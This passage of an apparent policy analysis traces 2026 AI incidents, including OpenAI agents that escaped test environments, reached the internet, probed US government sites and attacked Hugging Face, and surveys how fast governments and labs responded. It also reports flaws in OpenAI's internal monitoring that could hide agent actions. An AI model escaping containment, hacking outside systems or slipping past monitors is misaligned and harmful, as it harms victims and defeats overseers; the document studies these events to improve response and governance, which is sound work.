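*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of the first halt to late July. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August and described it in the past tense, so it must have begun by 4 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by the time of the announcement, OpenAI had introduced new rules and was continuing smaller-scale training and evaluations, but other training was still on hold, including the largest planned run.

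Under those rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the run. If this rule had existed on 27 June, the on-call staff would have needed a good reason to let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

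### The September halt

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced its new protections, an agent that was supposed to be offline reached the internet and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September. It caused no known damage, but Kahn points out that it was the first escape the company had reported since tightening its security.

The second halt also has two possible starting dates. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after another disclosure. But an OpenAI researcher wrote that use of the most capable models "remains stopped", which implies an earlier start. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) says training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start on 20 September, the day of the escape.

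If that is right, OpenAI went from escape to shutdown in about a day. In the summer, the first shutdowns came on 19 July, 22 days after the June alarm. The company had become much better at responding, though it had not improved containment enough to prevent the escape.

The September escape was the easiest case to trace because OpenAI's own tests had produced it. Many of the other incidents that became public that month had happened in the summer, and outsiders had found some of them first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on an almost abandoned German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

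On 25 September OpenAI said that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reports that the incidents did not appear to expose nonpublic information. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Kahn reports that Transluce also found signs of an attempt to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If OpenAI's agents were responsible, the people who responded quickly to the chatbot escape missed a more serious incident that same weekend.

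By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An organisation that hadn't noticed the activity might therefore have learned of a summer incident months after it happened.

Before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the repairs.

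### Why the warnings were so different

| | Mythos Preview | Hugging Face | September escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Before April | May | 20 September |
| Effective detection | Before April | 11–13 July by the victim, 19 July by OpenAI | Probably 20 September |
| Attribution | Known from the start | 20 July | Known from the start |
| Public disclosure | April | 16 July, source named on 21 July | 25 September |
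| Main response | Restricted release | Shutdown of the models, then a halt in training | Halt until 1 October |
| Warning before harm | Months | Two weeks or more for OpenAI, none for the victim | None, but no known harm |

Anthropic could give months of warning because the danger it had in mind required someone else to get the model. A company controls access to its model, at least until a thief or a rival removes that control. OpenAI's agents caused damage without a customer, a criminal or a product launch, and most of the damage was done by an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

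Slow adoption therefore offered no protection here. But Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit what a system can reach applies well, because the agents could do harm only after they got past limits that turned out to be too weak. Security veteran Jake Williams, quoted by Tom's Hardware, similarly called the episode a failure of control.

Anthropic had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Restricting who can use a model does little to control how it behaves during its developer's own tests.

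The kind of attack that happened in July was less of a surprise than the attack itself. Anthropic had announced in April that models were becoming very good at breaking into computers, and OpenAI was running the July tests to measure that ability. OpenAI still did not treat the alarm of 27 June as urgent. An institution needs to decide in advance which signs will make it stop, or it may recognise the danger in principle and still overlook it when it appears.

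### Near misses as evidence

None of the three events caused mass harm. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal data and some credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. An employee told Fortune that whenever the agents issued a potentially destructive cloud command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents were trying to pass a test, and causing damage would not have helped them pass.

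These cases therefore can't show how much time people would have to stop a system that was trying to do damage or stay in control. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning and left tens of thousands of messages. A system that hid its intentions might give fewer signs, and it might keep running after its developer shut down one set of computers. But a takeover would require many more steps than this attack did, and each would be another chance to notice it.

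The cases also provide very little evidence about biological weapons. An attacker has to obtain materials and work in a laboratory, which may take longer than a cyberattack, but investigators might see nothing until people fell ill.

The conditions of the tests were unusual, too. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its public products. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about development, because companies will keep switching off safeguards to find out what their models can do.

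Finally, we know only about incidents that someone detected and disclosed. The wiki episode became public after a long delay, which suggests that there may be others that are still undisclosed. We can learn about weak points in a response from three well-documented cases, but three are far too few to estimate how often a serious accident will come with a warning.

### How long a restricted ability stays restricted

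The extra time gained from Anthropic's decision in April lasted only until somebody offered the same ability without the safeguards. That will usually happen through open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall it.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Writing for Epoch AI, Barry reaches a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of several tests. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry as a whole seven to eight months behind the American frontier.

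A more recent comparison suggests that the gap has roughly held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model did about as well as Anthropic's in tests on three simulated networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, published its model's weights five months later, in November.

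If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, then the ability Anthropic restricted in April was freely available within seven months. The old trend implied that closed models would reach that level in November and open models between March and June 2027. The jump that Ho found therefore gave defenders about four to seven months less time to prepare than they would have expected.

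The price of using an ability also falls. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If an attack needs *C*<sub>0</sub> dollars' worth of AI today, then after *m* months it needs

$$C(m) = C_0 \times 13^{-m/12}$$

so the cost halves about every 3.2 months. The table shows what this would mean for a hacking campaign that needs $100,000 of AI when a developer first restricts the model.

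| Months after the restriction | Cost of the campaign | Probable availability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | Selected organisations |
| 4 | $43,000 | Open-weight models may begin to match it |
| 7 | $22,000 | Open-weight models have probably matched it |
| 12 | $7,700 | Anyone with suitable computers |
| 18 | $2,100 | Anyone with suitable computers |
| 24 | $590 | Anyone with suitable computers |

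A restriction therefore weakens in two stages. For the first four to seven months, it keeps the ability from nearly everyone except rivals that develop their own version and anyone who steals the weights. After that, the main obstacle is cost, which falls quickly. If a law took 18 months to start, the ability would already have been freely available for about a year, and using it would cost a forty-seventh as much.

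The cost figures are much rougher than the estimate of the lag. Epoch AI's average comes from benchmarks, and the rate at which costs fall varies widely between tasks. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with at most 47-fold at the average rate. Nobody has measured the trend for real attacks, which also need people, infrastructure and a way to profit.

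The lag could also shrink if leading Chinese developers caught up, or grow if they stopped publishing their weights. It is measured from a closed model's release, so it leaves out the time when only the developer has the model. That period gives only the developer longer to prepare, and the Hugging Face attack happened during it.

How much the lag helps defenders depends on how they use it. Rosen and Covino argue that limited access gives defenders an advantage only if they learn about flaws in time to install fixes. In October, six months after Anthropic's announcement, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software became public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees this as a sign that the danger from AI hacking has begun to materialise, and thinks the strain on emergency responders shows that the system is working. The timing fits the lag, but the wave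 could also reflect defenders finding more flaws through early access to strong models.

After a fix is published, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it. A browser company can update most of its users within days, but a hospital that needs nine months to replace the software on its medical equipment would still be exposed two to five months after attackers got an unrestricted model.

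## How quickly have governments acted?

Governments have generally acted quickly when they could use existing powers or ask companies to act voluntarily, and slowly when they wanted to impose new legal duties. In June 2026 the US government forced a commercial AI model offline three days after its launch. Six weeks later, the European Union postponed duties it had first proposed in 2021.

The table lists the main actions from fastest to slowest. Each time runs from the first formal proposal, unless the table names another starting event.

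| Action | Start | Takes effect | Time taken | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warning to bank chiefs | 7 April 2026 (Anthropic announces Mythos Preview) | 7 April 2026 | Same day | No |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 (launch) | 12 June 2026 | 3 days | Yes |
| US executive order on early access to models | 7 April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 2 June 2026 | 8 weeks | No |
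| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 (signing) | 31 December 2026 (first deadline) | 3 months | No |
| EU delay to its high-risk rules | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months | Yes, but it relaxes duties |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (US draft), most measures | December 2026 | June 2028 at the earliest | 18 months or more | Yes, if it passes |
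| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Yes |
| EU AI Act: banned uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | Yes |
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | Yes |
| EU AI Act: fines for breaking those duties | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | Yes |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | Yes |
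| EU AI Act: high-risk systems inside products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | Yes |

The table's figure of four years and three months overstates how long the EU took to regulate general-purpose models. Its 2021 proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT and had no rules for these models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

For comparison, at the rate METR measured in November, AI agents' time horizons grow by about 40% in eight weeks, tenfold in a year and almost 70-fold in 22 months.

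### Why some actions are so much faster

Governments can act quickly when the law already allows the action and few people have to agree to it. The Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models at once because Congress had given it power over exports years before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell needed no legal power to warn the banks. They only had to gather the bankers, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), many were already in Washington for another meeting.

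The executive order needed only the president's signature, but it was still delayed. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, while some people in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The order Trump signed less than two weeks later allows up to 30.

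Review under the order is voluntary, partly because the president may lack the power to require it. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who calls voluntary review the "legal ceiling" unless Congress acts. He sees no obvious basis in existing national security law for making a developer hand over a model.

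Binding laws take longer, though legislative debate can account for little of that time. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. The governor then negotiated changes until December, and the law gives companies another year to prepare. More than 18 of the 22 months between the bill's introduction and the law taking effect therefore come after the vote. California's SB 53 took effect only three months after the governor signed it, but 23 months after the introduction of a stronger bill that he vetoed in 2024.

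The EU took more than three years to agree on its AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. It then phased in the duties to give companies and regulators time to prepare. The rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loans, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as one reason that the detailed technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready.

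The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment came into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley reports, six days before the old deadline. Marilena Raouna, speaking for the Council's Cypriot presidency, called the deal "clear evidence of our institutions' ability to act swiftly", CoinGeek reports. She had a point, since the EU can change a law in eight months when it has a hard deadline and most of those affected want the change.

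It can also add duties to an existing law fairly quickly. The same amendment bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, from 2 December 2026, about seven months after the deal.

The delay did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which matter more in an emergency, so it is weak evidence about the EU's readiness for one. A bigger weakness was that the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking those duties until 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

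### What the warning and the order changed

The meeting on 7 April brought together the heads of five large banks. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, said it was meant to make sure they knew about the cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The bankers would have found out anyway, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly the same day. Bessent and Powell could add urgency, because a chief executive who hears about a danger from them is more likely to spend money on it.

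Nobody outside the banks can tell whether the meeting led them to repair their software any sooner. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, notes that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The bankers left without knowing what the government expected them to do. If one of the banks suffers a serious attack, a court may have to decide whether its directors ignored a warning that nobody wrote down. The post proposes that officials send a written summary to everyone who attends such a meeting and that each company pass it to its board's risk committee, steps that would take almost no time.

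The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). In the one compulsory part, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to assess how well models can hack, and developers may never learn the results, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. This assessment may help the government notice a dangerous model, but it gives officials no new power to stop one.

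Early access also doesn't ensure that governments will find a model's weaknesses themselves. Anthropic worked with the US government and others for weeks before Fable 5's launch to test the model's safeguards, but officials learned of the weakness that alarmed them in June from a report by Amazon researchers.

### The 18 days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for vetted partners. At 5:21 pm that Friday, the company received a US government letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it was switching off both models for everyone. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality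 in real time.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in late June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Officials responded impressively fast. Within three days of the launch, they had noticed a possible danger, decided what to do, found the legal authority and acted. The last stage took hours. A year earlier, few people would have expected any government to disable a leading AI model over a weekend.

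It is much less clear that the decision was right. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also says that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline.

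Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials could not have been sure of it on 12 June. They knew that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking and that someone had found a way past one of its safeguards. A more serious bypass might have followed. Stopping the model for a few days to find out was defensible, but taking 18 days to reverse a decision made in three at most is harder to defend. A government that can stop a model within hours also needs a way to check its reasons within days, or officials will hesitate to use the power next time.

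The controls changed how companies behave. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocks harmless requests more often too. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and supply computing power for their tests. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

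By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was describing a bill requiring approval before release as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. In six months, a voluntary system had come close to a licensing system without a vote in Congress. A company that has seen the government switch off a rival's product has a strong reason to submit its own model for review, even though Hogue-Spears may well have been right that the president can't compel it to.

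Anthropic objected to the process, saying that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through transparent and fair procedures set out in law. Such procedures would benefit its business, but they would also benefit public safety, because officials who have to write down their evidence are more likely to notice that a much weaker model can do the same thing.

Export controls would also have been a poor tool against the July attack, because they restrict who may use a model and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests. American staff could have continued those tests under an order like the one Anthropic received. The government has shown that it can act quickly against a product, but it has not shown that it can do the same with a dangerous experiment.

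### Promises and bills after the summer

The summer's incidents increased the pressure for binding rules. On 16 September, more than a dozen organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter (ARI, 2026) argues that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose, and asks Congress to let the government set enforceable safety standards.

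Thirteen days later, President Trump and AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

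Three months from signature to the first deadline is quick, but so far the accord has produced only dated commitments. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor has not examined anything. Auditors will also start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. The accord will matter if auditors can examine unreleased models and internal tests, where the July attack began, and if someone is required to act on their findings.

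Congress has been slower. In July, representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to accept independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Senate had bills for safety rules, a kill switch and a ban on superintelligence, but no timetable for voting on them, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

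By early December there were three serious proposals, and Hashim and his co-authors consider two of them the strongest so far. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would go:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
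- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The states have the only binding American laws written for frontier models, and the original FRONTIER Act was meant to replace differing state rules with a single national standard.

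Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. If they do so that January and the bill moves as fast as SB 53, which took about nine months from introduction to signature, the halting power would take effect in October 2027 and most of the other measures in April 2029.

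The halting power matters most in an emergency. But officials can only halt what they know about, and the evaluators who would tell them about dangerous internal tests are covered by the slow part of the bill.

### Does coordination need a crisis?

National measures can't stop a model that another country's company is running. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that countries will agree on binding rules in normal times. The United States and China each put national advantage first, smaller powers want access to the technology, and international bodies have little enforcement power. Their Chatham House study of how crises change governance, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, concludes that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

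Wilkinson and colleagues propose drafting treaties and smaller agreements in advance and leaving them dormant until they are needed. They argue that a crisis weakens the people who normally block agreement, but only for a while, so governments need to have something ready to sign. They don't want a crisis, and they don't expect one to produce good rules by itself.

Such a draft would need a settled core, including the main obligations, the wording and how countries would check compliance. It should come in separate modules, so governments can pick the ones that fit the crisis. And it should rely on existing bodies for enforcement, because a new one takes too long to build. The model is a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had drafted an amendment to an existing treaty on the ozone layer years before there was enough political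 support to adopt it.

The events of 2026 support only part of the thesis. Binding international rules are still missing, as Wilkinson and colleagues predicted, but governments did more without a catastrophe than one might expect from the study. The export controls came before anyone had reported serious harm from Fable 5, and the EU, California and New York had all passed binding laws by the end of 2025. In September 2026 the United States and China also reached an understanding on AI. This is a weak counterexample because it isn't a treaty, but it shows that the two governments can at least agree on something before a disaster.

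The thesis is hard to disprove. Its defenders can dismiss a modest agreement as too weak to count, and if countries sign a strong one after an incident like the one in July, they can call that incident the crisis. A fairer test would be whether countries accept binding international duties before any AI incident has killed someone or done damage on the scale of a financial crisis, and so far they haven't.

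Wilkinson and colleagues also explain why the July attack did little for international agreement. They think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, it affects a field where people already trust the experts, and institutions are ready to coordinate. The July attack had a clear cause and affected a field with trusted experts, but it involved two American companies, so Beijing had little reason to feel threatened.

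This is a problem for the most dangerous kinds of emergency. A failure that froze banks in every large economy would meet most of the four conditions, but a model that escaped from one country's developer and damaged another's hospitals would lead to accusations before a treaty. A takeover of the kind Christiano fears would leave nobody able to learn from it.

### What earlier crises show

Other crises followed the same pattern as AI policy, with emergency measures in weeks and lasting rules in months or years.

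| Crisis | Emergency law | Lasting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | | Treaty on early notification in force after 6 months, treaty on nuclear safety after 10 years |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | US bank rescue after 18 days | Dodd–Frank Act after 22 months |
| Covid-19 emergency declared by the World Health Organization, January 2020 | US relief package and UK Coronavirus Act after 8 weeks | International Pandemic Agreement adopted after 5 years 4 months |

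Slow lawmaking on AI therefore doesn't show that governments are unusually bad at dealing with it. The same legislatures that took years over banking and health rules passed enormous emergency laws in days once they agreed they had to. But eight weeks was too slow for Covid-19, which had spread around the world by then, and would be far too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted less than a week.

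The fastest measures were often based on existing drafts. In April 2008, five months before Lehman collapsed, US Treasury officials wrote a bank rescue plan that became known as "Break the Glass". British ministers took the Coronavirus Act through Parliament in six days, using a bill that civil servants had begun to prepare for an influenza pandemic. After Chernobyl, negotiators could start from guidelines on reporting accidents that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. These examples are good evidence for Chatham House's proposal, but they are easy to remember because the drafts were used, and nobody keeps a list of contingency plans that were never used or turned out to be useless.

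A draft doesn't remove the need for agreement, either. The House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Agreement would be harder to reach on Chatham House's treaties, because the United States and China would have to settle the core text in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that governments can discuss a draft more freely when signing it isn't yet on the agenda. That may be enough for a duty to warn other countries about an escaped model, which is a small commitment and helps everyone. It seems much less likely to work for inspections of data centres, where the two governments would be giving up secrets.

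The closest precedent may be WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, hadn't installed it. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. Britain then reorganised how it responds to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. An AI-assisted attack could easily unfold the same way.

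### Laws made in a hurry

The strongest objection to relying on a crisis is that frightened governments make bad laws. British police misused the Coronavirus Act almost immediately. Its powers over individuals covered only people who might be infectious, but officers used them to enforce the general lockdown. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 cases under the Act and found that all of them were wrong. After criminals shut down an American fuel pipeline in May 2021, officials issued emergency security rules for pipeline companies and had to revise them over the next two years, according to Notice & Comment.

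The export controls on Fable 5 had similar faults. Officials used a power over foreigners to deal with a technical weakness unrelated to nationality, and so cut off American users as well.

Some hasty laws work because they leave room to change course. The US Treasury asked Congress for money to buy the banks' bad mortgage investments. Eleven days after the bank rescue became law, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in the banks instead, which the law's wording allowed. This flexibility also gives officials a lot of power, so it needs other limits. Most provisions of the Coronavirus Act were set to expire after two years, and Parliament had to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary ones. An order to halt an AI model could expire after a week or two unless officials published their reasons for renewing it.

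Taking more time doesn't guarantee a good law. The EU spent more than three years on its AI Act and still had to postpone part of it. Hurried laws often fail because nobody has thought through how people will apply them. Laws that take longer often fail because the technology or the support for companies hasn't developed as legislators expected. Drafting a law in advance helps with the first problem if someone keeps the draft up to date.

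### What would show that governments are getting faster

The most useful figure is how long a developer's first alarm takes to reach an official with the power to act, but no government publishes it. OpenAI's public admission came 24 days after its June alarm. If officials hear about the next such alarm within a day or two, governments will have improved at the stage where they were weakest, even if Congress has passed no legislation.

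The accord will provide some evidence early in 2027. It would be a good sign if the companies named their auditors by the end of December, gave them access to internal tests, and changed something within weeks of a critical finding. If the standards for internal controls are delayed past January, or the auditors see only released models, the accord will have been quick but not very useful.

Assessing emergency powers requires measuring both how long a government takes to impose an order and how long it takes to correct a mistaken one. The benchmarks from June are three days for the first and 18 days for the second. A government would make progress even if it took a week to impose its next order, provided it published its evidence and, if the danger proved minor, lifted the order within a few days.

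The easiest way to speed up binding laws is to shorten the delay between the vote and the date they take effect. Duties to report incidents need much less preparation than technical standards do, and California's reporting rules took effect three months after the governor signed them. If the reporting duties in Congress's next bill started about as quickly, instead of after 18 months, officials could use their halting power in response to incident reports as well as the news. In Europe, the signs to watch are whether the technical standards are ready well before December 2027 and how long the Commission, which can now impose fines, takes to complete its first case against a developer of a general-purpose model.

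## Can a response be prepared in advance?

People can do much of the work of responding to an emergency before it begins. US Treasury officials, for example, drafted a bank rescue plan five months before Lehman Brothers collapsed. Preparation can shorten every stage of a response, though some more than others.

Suppose again that a model has escaped, that a company discovers this on Monday morning, and that the harm will come on Friday morning, 96 hours later. The table compares two regulators, using invented times.

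| Stage | Unprepared | Prepared | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 72 hours | 24 hours | A shorter reporting deadline |
| Attribute | 12 hours | 8 hours | Agreed access to the developer's logs |
| Decide | 24 hours | 4 hours | Written criteria and a named official who applies them |
| Gain authority | 48 hours | 1 hour | A standing power and a draft order |
| Act | 12 hours | 6 hours | Cloud companies that have rehearsed a shutdown |
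| Total | 168 hours | 43 hours | |

The prepared regulator finishes more than two days before the harm, and the unprepared one finishes three days after it. Neither a 24-hour reporting deadline nor a standing power to order a shutdown would be enough on its own. With only the deadline, the unprepared regulator would still need 120 hours. With both, it would need 73 hours and finish in time.

Recent reporting laws mainly shorten the first stage. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, points out that California, New York and the EU have made AI incident reports compulsory, but that "reporting is not response". No US federal plan covers what officials should do once a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

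### Preparing for loss of control

In their RAND report, Somani and colleagues make recommendations for detecting, escalating and containing a loss of control.

Detection now depends mostly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Few outsiders check the results. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and nobody may be monitoring a copy that someone has downloaded and modified. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on what loss of control is and which signs point to it. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed seven such signs, including attempts to manipulate the people who operate a system. A shared list would help an engineer who sees something odd persuade a manager that it matters. OpenAI's staff noticed the alarm of 27 June, but nothing obliged them to treat it as a reason to stop.

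Developers should write down who reports a problem to whom, and practise the procedure. Governments should consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns, since the first person to notice a problem may have an employer with a reason to delay reporting it.

Containment is the most technically difficult part of a response. Firewalls and malware detection are essential, but they may not contain a capable system. Somani and colleagues therefore advise developers to prepare measures they can apply quickly and adapt as an incident unfolds.

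This advice still leaves officials to decide when an incident becomes an emergency. A post on LessWrong, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, proposes a short list of events that would trigger immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm. They include the theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control, and AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Officials would then have to establish only whether the event had happened and could debate its seriousness later, though this would lead to more false alarms.

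Some responses could be automatic. US stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7%. This works because the halt is short and easy to reverse. Freezing the rented computers running an escaped agent might be similar, but switching off a model that hospitals rely on would not be.

### China's emergency framework

China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, according to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026). In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that divide incidents involving generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity.

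The guidelines use the four phases of China's general emergency law. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase.

| Phase | Aim | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make emergencies less likely and plan for them | Safeguards tied to dangerous abilities, direct lines between developers and officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Detect an emergency early | Regular tests, checks for suspicious requests, cloud companies that look for runaway copies |
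| Response and rescue | Limit the harm | Restrictions on a model inside and outside the company, loss of access to hardware |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigations that don't assign blame, exercises based on near misses |

The main advantage of these phases is that Chinese officials already use them for natural disasters and epidemics, so they would not have to invent a chain of command for AI. Officials also moved quickly in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and the national cyber-response team warned that OpenClaw might delete emails or production data if it misunderstood an instruction. That was a limited problem with a product already in use, so it is weak evidence of how China would handle an escaped model.

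The rules behind the plan are also less ambitious than the plan. A 2024 draft of China's security standard for generative AI mentioned self-replication and biological weapons, but the 2025 standard lists 31 risks in areas such as content, discrimination and reliability. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment that a service must pass before public launch. These tests would help with products, but they would come too late for an accident like the one in July, which mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Developers would also need to run them during development.

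Australia has no separate plan for an AI emergency. Its crisis framework assigns each hazard to a minister and a coordinating department, and the closest hazard to an AI emergency is a cyber incident, defined as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot coaching someone through making a biological weapon would not meet that definition, so officials might call in the wrong department and the wrong experts. The Strategist recommends that, before an emergency, Australia decide who may restrict a model or isolate a system and introduce AI companies and data centre operators to its crisis officials.

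### Planning for many emergencies at once

A plan can also be too specific. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues conclude from this that governments should stop ranking AI emergencies by likelihood, which nobody can estimate well, and instead ask which abilities would be useful in many of them. Defence planners call this approach capability-based planning.

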